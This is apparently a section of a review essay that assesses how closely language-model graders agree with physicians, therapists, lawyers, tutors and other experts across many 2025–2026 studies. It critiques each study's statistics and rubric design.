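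The definition of empathy was also narrow. A reply earned the top score only if it explicitly acknowledged the user's emotions, which a grader can check by finding the phrase in the text. Kumar and colleagues asked harder questions about supportive conversations, and their model graders could barely detect when a reply dismissed someone's feelings.

### Ranking answers to doctors' own questions

In June 2026, Feng, Patel and colleagues tested model graders on the kind of question that doctors ask while treating patients (*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*). They took 620 questions that physicians had submitted to OpenEvidence, a chatbot for clinicians, and had GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenEvidence answer each one.

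In the study, 149 physicians judged answers to questions matched to their specialties. Each physician saw two answers without knowing which systems had written them, and compared them on accuracy, clinical usefulness, quality of sources, ease of verification and completeness. The model graders, GPT-5.5, Gemini and Claude, then made the same comparisons. Their instructions were to act as an expert US physician, and they had no rubric or reference answer.

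Physicians ranked OpenEvidence first on all five questions, and the graders generally agreed. Below first place, their rankings often differed. Feng and colleagues measured the match with Kendall's rank correlation, which looks at every pair of systems. Four systems form six pairs, so

τ = (C − D) / 6

where C is the number of pairs that the grader and the physicians put in the same order, and D is the number they put in opposite orders. If the grader swaps two neighbouring systems, one pair moves from C to D and τ falls by 2/6, or one third. Each ranking can therefore score only −1, −2/3, −1/3, 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1.

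The published figures are averages over the five questions. The five rankings contain 30 pairs in total, so if there are no ties, we can convert each average back into the number of pairs that match the physicians' order.

| Grader | Average correlation with physicians | Pairs in the physicians' order, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.467 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.267 | 19 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.200 | 12 |
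| All three as a jury | −0.067 | 14 |

A grader that ordered the systems at random would get about 15 pairs right. GPT-5.5 and the jury, which combined all three models, did no better than this. Gemini clearly did better, but still reversed more than a quarter of the pairs. GPT-5.5 scored low partly because it favoured its own answers, which the physicians liked least. The jury did worse than either Gemini or Claude alone.

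Three decimal places overstate the precision of these differences. Gemini leads Claude by only three pairs. The five questions are also about the same answers, so a grader that overrates one system on accuracy will probably overrate it on usefulness too. The five rankings are therefore much less informative than five independent tests would be.

The physicians' ranking is also uncertain. On accuracy, their preferences put Claude 0.6 percentage points ahead of Gemini, but each figure has a margin of error of about 8 points. In a sensitivity analysis that resampled physicians instead of questions, Gemini led. A grader's τ could therefore rise or fall by a third of a point depending on which analysis is used as the expert ranking. When physicians compared these two models directly, they considered the answers equally accurate about 45% of the time.

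Physicians agreed only weakly with one another, with a weighted kappa of 0.09 for ease of verification and between 0.23 and 0.38 for the other questions. Feng and colleagues also report agreement of 74% to 77%, but they counted two ratings as agreeing if they were within one step on a five-point scale. Two people choosing at random would agree by this measure 52% of the time.

The physicians who took part may also be unrepresentative. OpenEvidence emailed 12,000 physicians, and 1.2% completed the survey. The company helped to plan the data collection, carried it out and paid the respondents, although its own product was one of the four systems. The researchers had no affiliation with OpenEvidence, and their statistician did not know which system was which during the analysis. About half of the physicians had OpenEvidence accounts, and they favoured its answers more strongly than the others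 did. But physicians without accounts also preferred its answers, and the model graders mostly did too, so familiarity with the product can't fully explain its lead.

The company's involvement casts more doubt on the claim that OpenEvidence is the best system than on the comparison of graders with physicians. The main limit of that comparison is that Feng and colleagues report only rankings of whole systems. A grader might choose the same answer as a physician in most individual comparisons and still rank two similar systems in the wrong order. The researchers have published the physicians' ratings, so others can check how often new graders make the same individual choices.

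A model jury did better in MedHELM, an evaluation that Borgohain and Mariathas cite. The intraclass correlation was 0.47 for the jury and 0.43 between clinicians. They suspect that the jury's advantage came from more consistent scoring, not better judgment. A developer therefore can't assume that adding more graders will make the scores reflect better medical judgment.

### Therapy and suicide risk

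Mental health studies have found mixed results on whether model graders can recognise unsafe replies. The results seem to depend largely on how precisely the rubric describes the danger.

For *CounselBench* (2025), Li, Yao and colleagues collected 2,000 evaluations from 100 mental health professionals of answers to questions from an online counselling forum. Three language models had written some of the answers and human therapists the rest. The professionals often marked the models' answers as unsafe, most commonly for giving medical advice that counsellors aren't authorized to give. Model graders given the same material overrated the models' answers and missed safety problems that the professionals had identified.

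In *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (October 2025), Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues used 70,000 ratings to compare four model graders with clinical experts on seven qualities of supportive replies. The graders generally gave higher scores than the experts did. The graders were reliable on guidance and informativeness, less precise on empathy, and sometimes unreliable on safety and relevance.

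A model grader matched clinicians much more closely in *VERA-MH* (2026), a suicide-risk evaluation. Bentley, Belli and colleagues had language models play users with varying levels of suicide risk in conversations with chatbots. Licensed clinicians and a model grader then rated the chatbots' behaviour using the same detailed scoring guide. Chance-corrected agreement was 0.77 among the clinicians and 0.81 between the grader and the clinicians' consensus.

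The comparison with a consensus favours the grader, but the result shows that a model can apply a clinical safety rubric well. A rubric can list particular behaviours to look for, such as whether the chatbot asked about suicidal thoughts or directed the user to a human. In *CounselBench*, by contrast, the grader had to recognise a danger that could be almost anything in the answer.

This explanation is plausible but untested, since the studies also used different models and different conversations. Simulated users may express suicidal thoughts more clearly than real users, which would make their conversations easier to grade. A hospital could reasonably use such a grader to compare versions of a chatbot before release, but it would need separate evidence before relying on the grader to find people at risk in real conversations.

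### Patients, rheumatologists and a grader

Only one of these studies asked patients to rate anything. It tested chatbots for people in Germany with rheumatic diseases such as rheumatoid arthritis. Wilhelmi, Bartsch and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Nationwide Multicentre Evaluation of Guideline-Grounded Large Language Model Chatbots*, built ten chatbots with GPT-4o, each drawing on the German clinical guideline for its disease. Between September 2025 and January 2026, users exchanged 6,291 questions and answers with them.

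Real users asked their own questions and rated 42.5% of the answers, and 92.9% of those ratings were likes. The study also included a questionnaire with 602 responses, in which 84.1% of users found the answers comprehensible.

A model grader, gpt-oss-120b, then rated the answers on a three-point scale for qualities such as correctness, safety and patient-readiness. It rated only 21.9% as patient-ready. At first sight, users were happy with answers they couldn't properly understand, and the grader detected the problem.

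But two experienced rheumatologists also rated 100 of the answers, and they were more generous than the grader. The 21.9% is therefore a poor substitute for expert ratings, and part of the gap comes from the grader's strictness. The percentages also measure different things. Users gave an overall opinion of the chatbot's language, while the grader scored one answer at a time. People who found the chatbot confusing may also have left without filling in the questionnaire.

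The grader may also agree less with the rheumatologists on new answers than it did in the study, because Wilhelmi and colleagues refined its prompt using the ratings of the same 100 answers they tested it on. One of their measures counted the grader as correct if it matched either rheumatologist, which is easier than matching a particular one.

This study comes close to the comparison that developers need, because it has user ratings, expert ratings and a model grader for the same chatbots. However, too few answers have both user and expert ratings. If users rated the 100 answers at the usual rate, about 42 had a like or a dislike, and only about 3 had a dislike. Three dislikes are too few to show whether users reject the same answers as rheumatologists. Users disliked 190 answers in total, and having the two doctors rate another hundred or so of those would have helped considerably.

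### Which clinical judgements can a grader take over?

Model graders are best suited to questions with a definite answer that they can find in the material they receive, such as whether a reply contradicts a reference answer or whether AIVA stayed within its scope. Collaco and colleagues cite two further studies in which graders assessed clinical summaries. Croxford and colleagues (2025) found an intraclass correlation of 0.818 with human evaluators, and Grolleau and colleagues (2025) found a kappa of about 0.81 between a jury of models and a panel of physicians checking facts.

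Model graders agree with clinicians much less reliably when the clinician has to decide what matters for a particular patient. Collaco and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Williams and colleagues, in which models graded answers to questions from community health workers. The best grader matched human evaluators on only 4 of 11 criteria. The weak results on completeness in ophthalmology and on safety in counselling fit this pattern. So does the low agreement in Feng and colleagues' study, though the physicians in that study often disagreed with each other.

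The direction of the errors also varies. The Japanese graders and the rheumatology grader were stricter than physicians, while graders in the two broad counselling studies were too lenient. A hospital therefore can't correct for leniency by subtracting a fixed amount from every grader's score, because this would make the stricter graders' scores worse. It has to compare the grader with its own clinicians on its own material. Reviews of model grading in healthcare also recommend using graders to support clinicians instead of replacing them.

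None of this shows that a grader would do better than patients. HealthBench, its Japanese adaptation, the perioperative and ophthalmology studies and the study of clinical queries all compared models with doctors and had no lay raters. The three mental health evaluations also compared models with professionals. Patients would probably be worse than a grader at spotting a wrong dose. But they may do quite well on some of the points on which graders and physicians disagreed in the Mayo Clinic study. The most common disagreement there was over whether AIVA had answered the question, which the person who asked it is in a good position to judge.

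## How closely do they match lawyers, teachers and other professionals?

As in medicine, model graders in other fields seem to agree with specialists best when a specialist has already decided what a good answer must contain. Law is a useful comparison because researchers there have tried methods ranging from detailed checklists to broad marking schemes.

### Checklists for law and finance

For *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), 182 professionals wrote 1,100 legal and financial tasks based on their own work and on questions from clients. Each task has 10 to 30 criteria, weighted from −10 to 10 as in HealthBench. Every criterion had to cover a single point, be clearly true or false, and contain all the information needed to check it. One criterion deducts points if a response discusses Section 355 of the US tax code, which the expert who wrote the criterion had judged irrelevant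 to the question. A grader can therefore apply it without knowing any tax law.

Two experts and three models then checked GPT-5's and Claude Sonnet 4.5's responses to 101 of the tasks. The tasks averaged nearly 18 criteria each, so each rater probably gave about 3,500 yes-or-no verdicts.

| | Kappa | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 with experts | 0.605 | 0.802 |
| o4-mini with experts | 0.603 | 0.801 |
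| Claude Haiku 4.5 with experts | 0.535 | 0.765 |
| Experts with one another | 0.589 | 0.813 |

Akyürek and colleagues compared each model with the two experts separately instead of with their consensus, which makes this comparison fairer than most. They conclude that GPT-4.1 and o4-mini agree with an expert about as well as another expert does.

The experts' two figures are inconsistent, though. When two raters give yes-or-no verdicts on the same items, macro-F1 can't exceed (1 + κ) / 2. The experts' kappa of 0.589 therefore limits their macro-F1 to 0.795, but it is given as 0.813, which would require a kappa of at least 0.626. The models' figures are all within the limit. Either one of the experts' figures is wrong or the two come from different calculations. If the macro-F1 is right, the experts agreed with each other more than GPT-4.1 agreed with them, but only by about 0.02, so GPT-4.1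 still did well.

It is more surprising that the experts didn't agree better with each other. In a separate check, independent experts accepted 93.9% of the criteria as valid, but two experts who applied the criteria to the same responses reached a kappa of only about 0.6. For example, two lawyers can agree that an answer must explain a certain risk but disagree about whether a vague sentence does so.

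### A Polish law exam

Poland's National Appeal Chamber decides disputes over public contracts. In the written part of its entrance exam, candidates draft a judgment in a given case and need 50 points out of 100 to pass. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik, a small Polish model, each write one judgment. The exam committee marked the three judgments, and then GPT-4o marked them using criteria taken from the committee's documents and a correct legal analysis of the case.

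| Criterion (maximum) | Committee's marks for GPT-4.1 / Claude / Bielik | GPT-4o's marks for the same scripts |
|---|---|---|
| Construction of the judgment (20) | 18 / 10 / 1 | 15 / 18 / 15 |
| Legal provisions (30) | 0 / 0 / 0 | 28 / 28 / 28 |
| Analysis of the facts (30) | 5 / 8 / 4 | 27 / 27 / 25 |
| Logic (10) | 7 / 5 / 0 | 10 / 9 / 9 |
| Language and style (10) | 7 / 7 / 3 | 8 / 8 / 8 |
| Total (100) | 37 / 30 / 8 | 88 / 90 / 85 |

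The committee failed all three scripts, while GPT-4o passed them all comfortably. Karp and colleagues point out that the committee's totals spanned 29 points and GPT-4o's only 5. These ranges cover different pairs of scripts, because GPT-4o gave Claude's the highest total. The committee ranked GPT-4.1 best and Bielik worst, and GPT-4o's totals for those two differed by only 3 points.

The largest disagreement was over legal provisions. The committee found that the models had misapplied provisions, cited some that don't exist, or merely repeated those in the case description. GPT-4o gave each script 28 out of 30 points for this criterion, but it would have passed all three even if it had given them zero on it. Its scores exceeded the committee's by between 51 points, for GPT-4.1's script, and 77, for Bielik's.

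GPT-4o had the correct analysis, but it had to decide for itself which departures from that analysis mattered and how many of the 30 points to deduct for each. The criterion for legal provisions was broad: whether a script used existing, necessary and applicable laws. A *PRBench* criterion would have named a provision that the script had to cite. This difference probably explains part of the contrast between GPT-4o's poor results here and the results in *PRBench*, but the two studies also differ in language, legal system and grader, and nobody marked the Polish scripts with a detailed checklist.

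Three scripts are far too few to support the paper's title. The committee may also have marked them more harshly because it probably knew that models had written them, though citing a non-existent article is a serious error in any script.

A lay person would also have found the scripts hard to mark. GPT-4.1's looked almost like a professional's work, and the judgments seemed legally valid even to the committee at first, so someone without legal training would have had little reason to look closer.

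### Court judgments

In *AppellateGen*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models draft judgments in Chinese appeal cases using the first court's judgment and any new evidence. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored the drafts from 0 to 5 on four qualities, and four legal experts evaluated a sample of 50 cases. The rank correlation between the grader and the experts was 0.770 for the verdict, 0.710 for the reasoning, 0.630 for the use of law and 0.453 for the facts.

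The verdict was probably the easiest to score because the prompt told the grader to give 0 if the draft contradicted the real court's decision to affirm or reverse. Much of the verdict score therefore required only a comparison, although Yang and colleagues describe the scoring as "reference-free". To score the facts, the grader had to notice whether a draft had left out new evidence, and model graders also struggled with omissions in several of the medical studies. With 50 cases, the margin of error around the correlation of 0.453 runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.65.

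The grader and the experts had a kappa of 0.452 on whether the outcome was to affirm or reverse. Yang and colleagues call this substantial agreement, but it is moderate by the usual convention, and it seems low for a question whose answer was in the grader's instructions. They also don't report how well the four experts agreed with each other on any of these scores.

The correlations can't rule out inflated marks like those GPT-4o gave in the Polish exam. GPT-4o passed three scripts that had failed, but its marks still have a rank correlation of 0.5 with the committee's, because it put only the top two scripts in the wrong order. That is higher than the 0.453 for facts.

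In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) studied software that predicts whether the European Court of Human Rights found a violation. Two techniques extracted passages from each case meant to explain the prediction, and a legal expert chose passages from the same cases for comparison. Another expert then judged whether each set supported a finding of a violation and whether it was sufficient to reach that finding. Three open-weight models answered the same two questions.

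The best result was a kappa of 0.40, for Llama 3.1 70B on sufficiency. Its 95% interval runs from 0.05 to 0.71, so the true agreement could be almost nil or quite good. The test used only 30 sets of passages, from ten cases. Each model answered both questions with three prompts, and only 2 of the 18 intervals lie entirely above zero.

Many of the sets should have been easy to reject. One technique produced fragments such as "the city . 6 . on an", and the expert rejected nine of its ten sets on both questions. Showing the models some of the expert's other verdicts, with explanations, had no consistent effect. On sufficiency, kappa fell from 0.40 to 0.30 for Llama and rose from −0.03 to 0.20 for Google's Gemma, and both changes are well within the margins of error. All three models date from 2024 or earlier, so the study provides little evidence about current graders. It also relied on a single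 expert's verdicts, even though four legal experts had needed twelve pilot decisions to settle the guidelines for judging the passages.

### Mixed professional work and research

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) covers tasks from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and engineering. Experts from each occupation compared a model's work with a professional's without knowing which was which. OpenAI's automated grader agreed with the experts about 66% of the time, and the experts agreed with one another about 71% of the time. OpenAI calls the grader experimental and does not treat it as a replacement for experts.

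On *SciArena* (2025), researchers ask questions about the scientific literature and vote for the better of two answers. Their votes are both user ratings and expert judgments, which is unusual among the studies here. The best model grader, OpenAI's o3, picked the answer the researchers preferred about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Since the users were experts, a difference between lay and expert taste can't explain the disagreement.

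For research reports, the grader appeared to do better than an expert. Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *The Alien Space of Science*, generated research ideas about language models and had an automated system test the ideas in experiments and write reports. GPT-5.5 judged which of two reports was better. To check its judgments, the researchers recruited 50 people online with graduate degrees and a background in computer science or AI. Five of them judged each of ten pairs, using the same criteria as GPT-5.5.

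GPT-5.5 agreed with individual experts on 68% of judgments, while experts agreed with one another 58% of the time. It matched the expert majority on eight of the ten pairs. Artiles and colleagues conclude that it follows the expert consensus more closely than a typical expert does.

The sample is too small to establish this. The 95% interval for the 68% runs from 54% to 80%, which includes the experts' 58%. Random guessing would match the majority on at least eight of ten pairs about 5% of the time. Some of the majorities were also narrow, since 58% agreement means the five experts split three to two on at least one pair and possibly as many as seven.

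However, 68% is closer to the highest possible score than it looks, because the experts were so divided. Even a grader that always sided with the majority could have agreed with only 72% to 78% of the individual judgments.

### When is it impressive to match an expert?

GPT-4.1 in *PRBench* and GPT-5.5 in the research test agreed with experts at least as much as the experts seemed to agree with each other. But the *PRBench* result is much stronger evidence of a good grader, because its experts agreed with each other far more than those in the research test did.

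Suppose that one report in each pair really is better, and that each expert identifies it with probability q, independently of the others. Two experts then agree with probability

q² + (1 − q)²

For this to equal 0.58, q must be 0.7, so each expert is right 70% of the time. The same calculation for *PRBench* gives about 88%, assuming that yes and no verdicts are equally common. A grader as good as another expert would therefore be wrong in about one in eight *PRBench* verdicts and three in ten comparisons of research reports.

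The low agreement on the reports also makes it hard to tell how good GPT-5.5 was. If it finds the better report with probability g, it agrees with an expert with probability

0.7g + 0.3(1 − g)

Setting this to 0.68 gives g = 0.95, so GPT-5.5 may have been right almost every time and much better than the experts. But the lower end of the interval, 54%, gives g = 0.6, which would make it worse than an expert. The upper end would require g above 1, so the data are compatible with anything from a poor grader to a perfect one.

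The same 68% could also arise if neither report in a pair was scientifically better, but experts chose the more polished one 70% of the time and GPT-5.5 chose it 95% of the time. The calculation is identical, but GPT-5.5 would then have been measuring polish. More pairs would narrow the interval but couldn't show which explanation is right. For that, the researchers would need evidence of which report was better that didn't depend on the same kind of quick comparison, such as a careful review or an attempt to reproduce the experiments.

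Low agreement among experts can come from a vague question, careless reading or a real difference of professional opinion. Developers should look for the cause before concluding that a grader is good because it agrees with experts more often than the experts agree with each other. A narrower question or more reading time might raise the experts' agreement, and the grader would then have a higher figure to match.

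### Maths tutors

A study of maths tutoring shows that reliability can be high even when individuals agree only modestly. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to score replies to primary school pupils who had made a mistake. In one conversation, a pupil had to work out 6 times 9 plus 2 and answered 99. One reply gave the whole calculation and the answer, 56, while another asked the pupil to work out 6 times 9 first. Both replies are polite and contain correct maths, so a rater has to judge which one will help a child learn.

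Cho and colleagues checked GPT-4o's scores against ratings from eight tutors, four undergraduates and four PhD students, who had relevant experience but weren't necessarily trained teachers. The tutors rated 40 replies from 0 to 10 on how useful, caring and human they sounded, with six tutors rating each reply. The rank correlation between GPT-4o's scores and the tutors' average was reportedly 0.707 overall and 0.541 for usefulness.

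The tutors' ratings of overall quality had an intraclass correlation of 0.81 for one half of the replies and 0.77 for the other, which Cho and colleagues describe as good reliability. These figures describe the average of six tutors. A standard formula converts the reliability R of an average of k raters into the reliability of one:

R₁ = R / (k − (k − 1)R)

With six raters, 0.81 becomes 0.42 and 0.77 becomes 0.36. Individual tutors therefore agreed only modestly.

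For usefulness, the average of six tutors' ratings had a reliability of 0.82 in both halves, which implies 0.43 for a single tutor. One tutor's ratings should then correlate with the average of six others at about √(0.43 × 0.82), or 0.59. GPT-4o's correlation of 0.541 is close to this, and with only 40 replies the difference could easily be due to chance. For overall quality, the same method predicts about 0.55 for a single tutor, so GPT-4o, at 0.707, would match the average better than one tutor does. Cho and colleagues averaged GPT-4o's scores over ten runs, which probably raised its correlations a little.

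A grader that matches one tutor on usefulness still has plenty of room to improve, since a perfect grader could reach a correlation of about 0.9 with the six tutors' average. The 40 replies also varied widely by design, coming from novice tutors, expert teachers and GPT-4o with different kinds of guidance. A school choosing between two good tutoring systems would be comparing replies of more similar quality, and GPT-4o would probably agree with tutors less often on those.

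## What makes a model grader agree with experts?

In medicine, law and finance, model graders agreed with experts most when an expert had already specified what a good answer contains. But the studies compared also used different graders, tasks and experts, so those differences could explain the pattern instead. A better test changes only one condition. Researchers have run such tests for some of the conditions that might matter, but for others they changed several things at once.

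### Turning one question into four

*ClinConsensus*, a Chinese medical benchmark (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026; a different Zheng led the MT-Bench study), describes a 62-year-old man who has had high blood pressure for ten years. He had been getting chest tightness on exertion, and then one night he broke into a sweat and had chest pain, which went away by itself.

Suppose a chatbot tells him that chest pain has many causes, including stress and heartburn, and that the pain passing is a good sign. It suggests he rest, keep taking his tablets and see his doctor this week for an ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity.

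A model told only to rate the safety of this advice from 1 to 5 might give it a 4, because nothing in it is plainly false and it tells him to see a doctor. A cardiologist would probably give it a 1 or a 2, because the symptoms could mean a heart attack and waiting several days could kill him.

The benchmark's criteria for this case suggest four yes-or-no questions that could replace the scale.

| Does the reply... | Answer |
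|---|---|
| say that the symptoms could be a heart emergency? | No |
| tell him to get emergency care? | No |
| recommend an ECG? | Yes |
| avoid telling him to change his medication without a doctor? | Yes |

The reply meets two of the four criteria, or 50%. A model, a cardiologist and the patient would probably all judge the four criteria the same way, because the criteria already contain the medical knowledge and checking them requires little more than reading the reply.

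But 50% seems too high for advice that could kill someone. An expert also has to decide how much each criterion counts. If the two emergency criteria are worth 10 points each and the other two are worth 2 each, the reply gets 4 of 24 points, or 17%. *ClinConsensus* weights all 30 of a case's criteria equally, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that this ignores differences in severity.

### RubricsTree

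The largest reported improvement comes from RubricsTree, which Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) developed at Google to grade chatbots that give health advice based on a person's wearable and laboratory data. One physician and eight health researchers and engineers reviewed about 4,000 real questions and wrote more than 100 yes-or-no criteria, which they arranged in a tree from broad abilities to specific checks. For each new question, a model works down the tree to select the relevant criteria, and the grader judges the answer against each one.

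Zhang and colleagues compared RubricsTree with an earlier Google method that scores answers against general principles. RubricsTree's intraclass correlation with six experts was 0.876, compared with 0.291 for the earlier method, and its kappa was 0.787, compared with 0.431. RubricsTree had the higher kappa for all four kinds of question. Its kappa reached 1.000 on questions about the user's health data, but only 0.657 on explanations of medical topics.

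The content, selection and weights of the criteria also changed, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of breaking a judgment into criteria. The experts' task seems to have changed as well. Zhang and colleagues calculated kappa for each criterion, so the experts apparently answered the same narrow questions as the grader. If so, the high agreement shows that the grader applies the criteria as experts do, but not that experts who read the answers without criteria would have reached the same conclusions. In the chest pain case, the grader and the experts could agree on all four answers and still give the reply 50%.

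Only one of the six experts was a physician. The panel was only "mostly" separate from the one that wrote the criteria, so some experts may have been judging with criteria they had helped write.

The weights have the same problem as the 50% score. Each branch of the tree divides its weight equally among the branches below it, so a criterion L at depth K has the weight

W(L) = 1/c₁ × 1/c₂ × … × 1/c_K

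where each c is the number of branches at that level. If the tree has two main branches, one with 2 criteria and the other with 10, each criterion on the first has a weight of 1/4 and each on the second has a weight of 1/20. A criterion's weight thus depends on how many neighbours it has, not on how much harm a failure would do.

A fault can also go unnoticed because the model never selects the criterion that would catch it. When experts chose the relevant criteria themselves, the model had selected 69% of them. When experts only reviewed and corrected the model's list, that figure rose to 90%. The 69% is probably more accurate, because people tend to accept a list they are given, although Zhang and colleagues take the higher agreement as support for the system.

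The best evidence for RubricsTree comes from a test that doesn't depend on experts. Zhang and colleagues gave the chatbot false health data, such as invented glucose readings, and checked whether its answers scored lower than answers based on the correct data. With RubricsTree, the scores fell in at least 97% of cases for every kind of question. With the earlier method, they fell in about half, as random variation would produce. When the researchers instead removed important instructions from the chatbot's prompt, RubricsTree gave lower scores in only 63% to 76% of cases. Some answers may have been just as good without the instructions, so the grader wasn't necessarily wrong.

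### Do criteria help lay raters too?

*A scalable framework for evaluating health language models* (Metwally and McDuff, 2025), an earlier Google study, compared two ways of rating answers about diabetes, heart disease and obesity. Experts, non-experts and an automated grader used either ordinary rating scales or "precise Boolean" rubrics, which replace each scale with several yes-or-no questions. Raters agreed with each other significantly more when they used the yes-or-no questions.

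The full list of questions took people too long, so the researchers had Gemini pick out the relevant ones for each answer. Gemini's selection matched the majority view of three medical experts 77% of the time. The shorter list cut rating time by more than half and kept the higher agreement.

The researchers also used real data from 141 people with metabolic conditions. A model answered health questions using each person's full data, then again without the test results most relevant to their condition. The automated grader consistently scored the second set of answers lower when it graded them with yes-or-no questions, but its ratings on a scale changed less and sometimes rose.

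Metwally and McDuff conclude that automated grading was on par with experts, but the questions in their rubric were unusually easy to automate. Zhang and colleagues, who include both Metwally and McDuff, describe that rubric as checking only whether an answer covers the user's data. A rater can tell whether an answer mentions a cholesterol reading without knowing any medicine.

If yes-or-no criteria also bring non-experts closer to experts, some of the model's apparent advantage over lay people may come from the rubric, or from the long guide that the model received in the empathy study. A fair test would have a model and lay people rate the same answers with and without the criteria, and compare all four sets of ratings with those of experts who had no rubric.

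Even if lay people did just as well with a rubric, the model would still have a practical advantage, because it can answer 30 questions about every reply at little cost and few users would answer that many. A developer could still learn more from users by replacing the star rating with one well-chosen question. For example, the parent of the feverish baby could say whether the chatbot asked the baby's age, even without knowing that age matters.

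### Who has to write the criteria?

Good criteria take a long time to write. Physicians spent about 8 to 16 hours on each *ClinConsensus* case, including its 30 criteria, and others spent another 2 to 4 hours reviewing it. For 2,500 cases, the writing alone comes to almost 30,000 hours.

For *LiveMedBench*, Yan, Ji and colleagues (2026) used a cheaper method, in which a small model turned physicians' answers into grading criteria, about six per answer. The answers came from verified physicians in online medical communities. They report that grading with these criteria matched physicians' judgments much more closely than having a model give an overall score. They checked the grading with two physicians on 50 cases.

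Such criteria omit whatever the original answer left out. If the physician forgot to ask about the baby's age, no criterion will cover it. Yan and colleagues discard cases in which the advice contradicts published medical evidence, but this doesn't reveal missing advice. They also assign each case a main theme and drop facts that don't fit it. For a case about emergency referral, they would ignore long-term dietary advice, even if a chatbot's diet plan were dangerous.

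Having users write the criteria is probably worse. *iRULER* (Bai, Muller and colleagues, 2026) cites education research in which people without the relevant expertise wrote ambiguous rubrics, which made raters less consistent. That fits the nutrition study in which lay people listed no criteria about the safety of a diet.

Even physicians' criteria can be too vague to apply consistently. Two groups of physicians applied the *ClinConsensus* criteria to the same answers. In one case, a patient with diabetes reported chest tightness and near-fainting. The groups agreed almost completely on Grok 4.1 Fast's answer (macro-F1 0.921), but on Claude Opus 4.6's answer macro-F1 was 0.253, far lower than two groups guessing at random would usually get. Claude's answer was broadly right but left much of the specific advice implicit, and the groups disagreed on whether that was enough. A rule that only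 explicit statements count might have prevented this, though Zheng and colleagues didn't test one.

### Training a grader on expert verdicts

A developer can also train the grader on experts' decisions. Zheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on about 52,000 physicians' decisions about whether an answer met a criterion. They then tested it on 82,500 decisions about answers from 11 other chatbots.

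| Grader | Macro-F1 with physician group 1 | With group 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, prompted | 0.779 | 0.738 | 0.759 |
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 0.782 | 0.771 | 0.777 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 0.844 | 0.808 | 0.826 |

Comparing 0.759 with 0.826 exaggerates the effect of training, because the two figures also come from different models. The fair comparison is between the two versions of Qwen, which differ by 0.049.

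That is still a decent gain, because disagreement between the physicians left limited room for improvement, as in HealthBench. If the two groups agree on a share p of the verdicts, a grader's average agreement with them can't exceed

p + (1 − p)/2 = (1 + p)/2

The groups' macro-F1 with each other averaged 0.772. They answered "yes" about half the time, so macro-F1 is close to the share of verdicts that match. Because a grader can't match every group when the groups disagree, its average agreement with them can reach only about 0.89. Training closed a little under half of the gap between the untrained model and that limit.

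The gain may be smaller on new questions. Each physician group judged 23 chatbots' answers to 250 cases. Zheng and colleagues trained the grader on answers from 12 of the chatbots and tested it on answers from the other 11. Judging by the numbers, both sets cover the same 250 cases, so the grader had probably already seen the test criteria with physicians' verdicts on other answers. It may have learned how physicians interpret those particular criteria as well as how they judge in general. Both would help a hospital that wants to grade answers to a fixed set of questions, but only the general knowledge would help a company whose users can ask anything.

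GPT-5.1 did worse than the untrained Qwen model partly because it was strict. It considered 36.9% of the criteria met, while the two groups of physicians considered 51.0% and 54.3% met. It therefore had to disagree with them on at least 14% and 17% of the verdicts, respectively. A more lenient prompt might have reduced this disagreement without any training.

Training on too few labels may not help at all, which could explain the poor results that Saakyan and colleagues got with creative writing.

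### Rating scales and worked examples

Changing the prompt costs much less than training a model, and one of the simplest changes is to use a different rating scale. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (January 2026), Li, Zhao and colleagues had 12 graduate students and six models score the same 150 items on three scales. The table gives the intraclass correlation between the students' and the models' average scores.

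| Material | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of two sentences | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
| Moral choices | 0.891 | 0.843 | 0.857 |
| Toxic language | 0.862 | 0.832 | 0.834 |
| News summaries | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| Truthfulness | 0.565 | 0.404 | 0.476 |
| Chatbot answers (MT-Bench) | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |
| All items | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the 0–5 scale gives the best agreement overall, although a different scale did best on two of the six kinds of material. The effect is so small that it could be partly noise. On the 0–10 scale, one model's agreement ranged from 0.694 to 0.753 when only the setting that controls the randomness of its output changed. That range is wider than the gap between the best and worst scales in the last row.

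The material being rated mattered far more than the scale. Raters could use fractions on all three scales, so the study tested the range of the numbers rather than how many steps a scale should have. The human raters were not specialists in the material, so the results may not apply to experts.

Adding worked examples to the prompt did not consistently help in JUDGE-BENCH or the study of human rights judgments, and telling GPT-4 to act as an expert made little difference. A few examples may contain too little information, since the trained Qwen model learned from tens of thousands.

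### Stronger models and panels

In the study by Li and colleagues, the choice of model affected agreement more than the choice of scale did. Every model received the same items and instructions, but agreement with the students on the 0–5 scale ranged from 0.596 for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to 0.816 for GPT-4o.

Stronger models seem to have much less of an advantage when they grade against detailed criteria. Qwen3-8B agreed with physicians slightly better than GPT-5.1 did, and in the Japanese version of HealthBench, a model with 27 billion parameters came first and GPT-6.1-Sol last. A plausible explanation is that a grader with detailed criteria doesn't have to work out what matters and mostly has to read carefully, which small models can now do. None of these studies tested this directly by having weak and strong models grade the same answers with and without the criteria.

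A developer can also average the scores of several models. If every model's errors have the same variance and any two models' errors have a correlation of ρ, averaging k models multiplies the error variance by

ρ + (1 − ρ)/k

Averaging the scores of six models with unrelated errors cuts the error variance to 17% of a single model's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls only to 58%. Adding more models can't bring it below 50%, because averaging reduces the errors specific to each model but not the ones they share.

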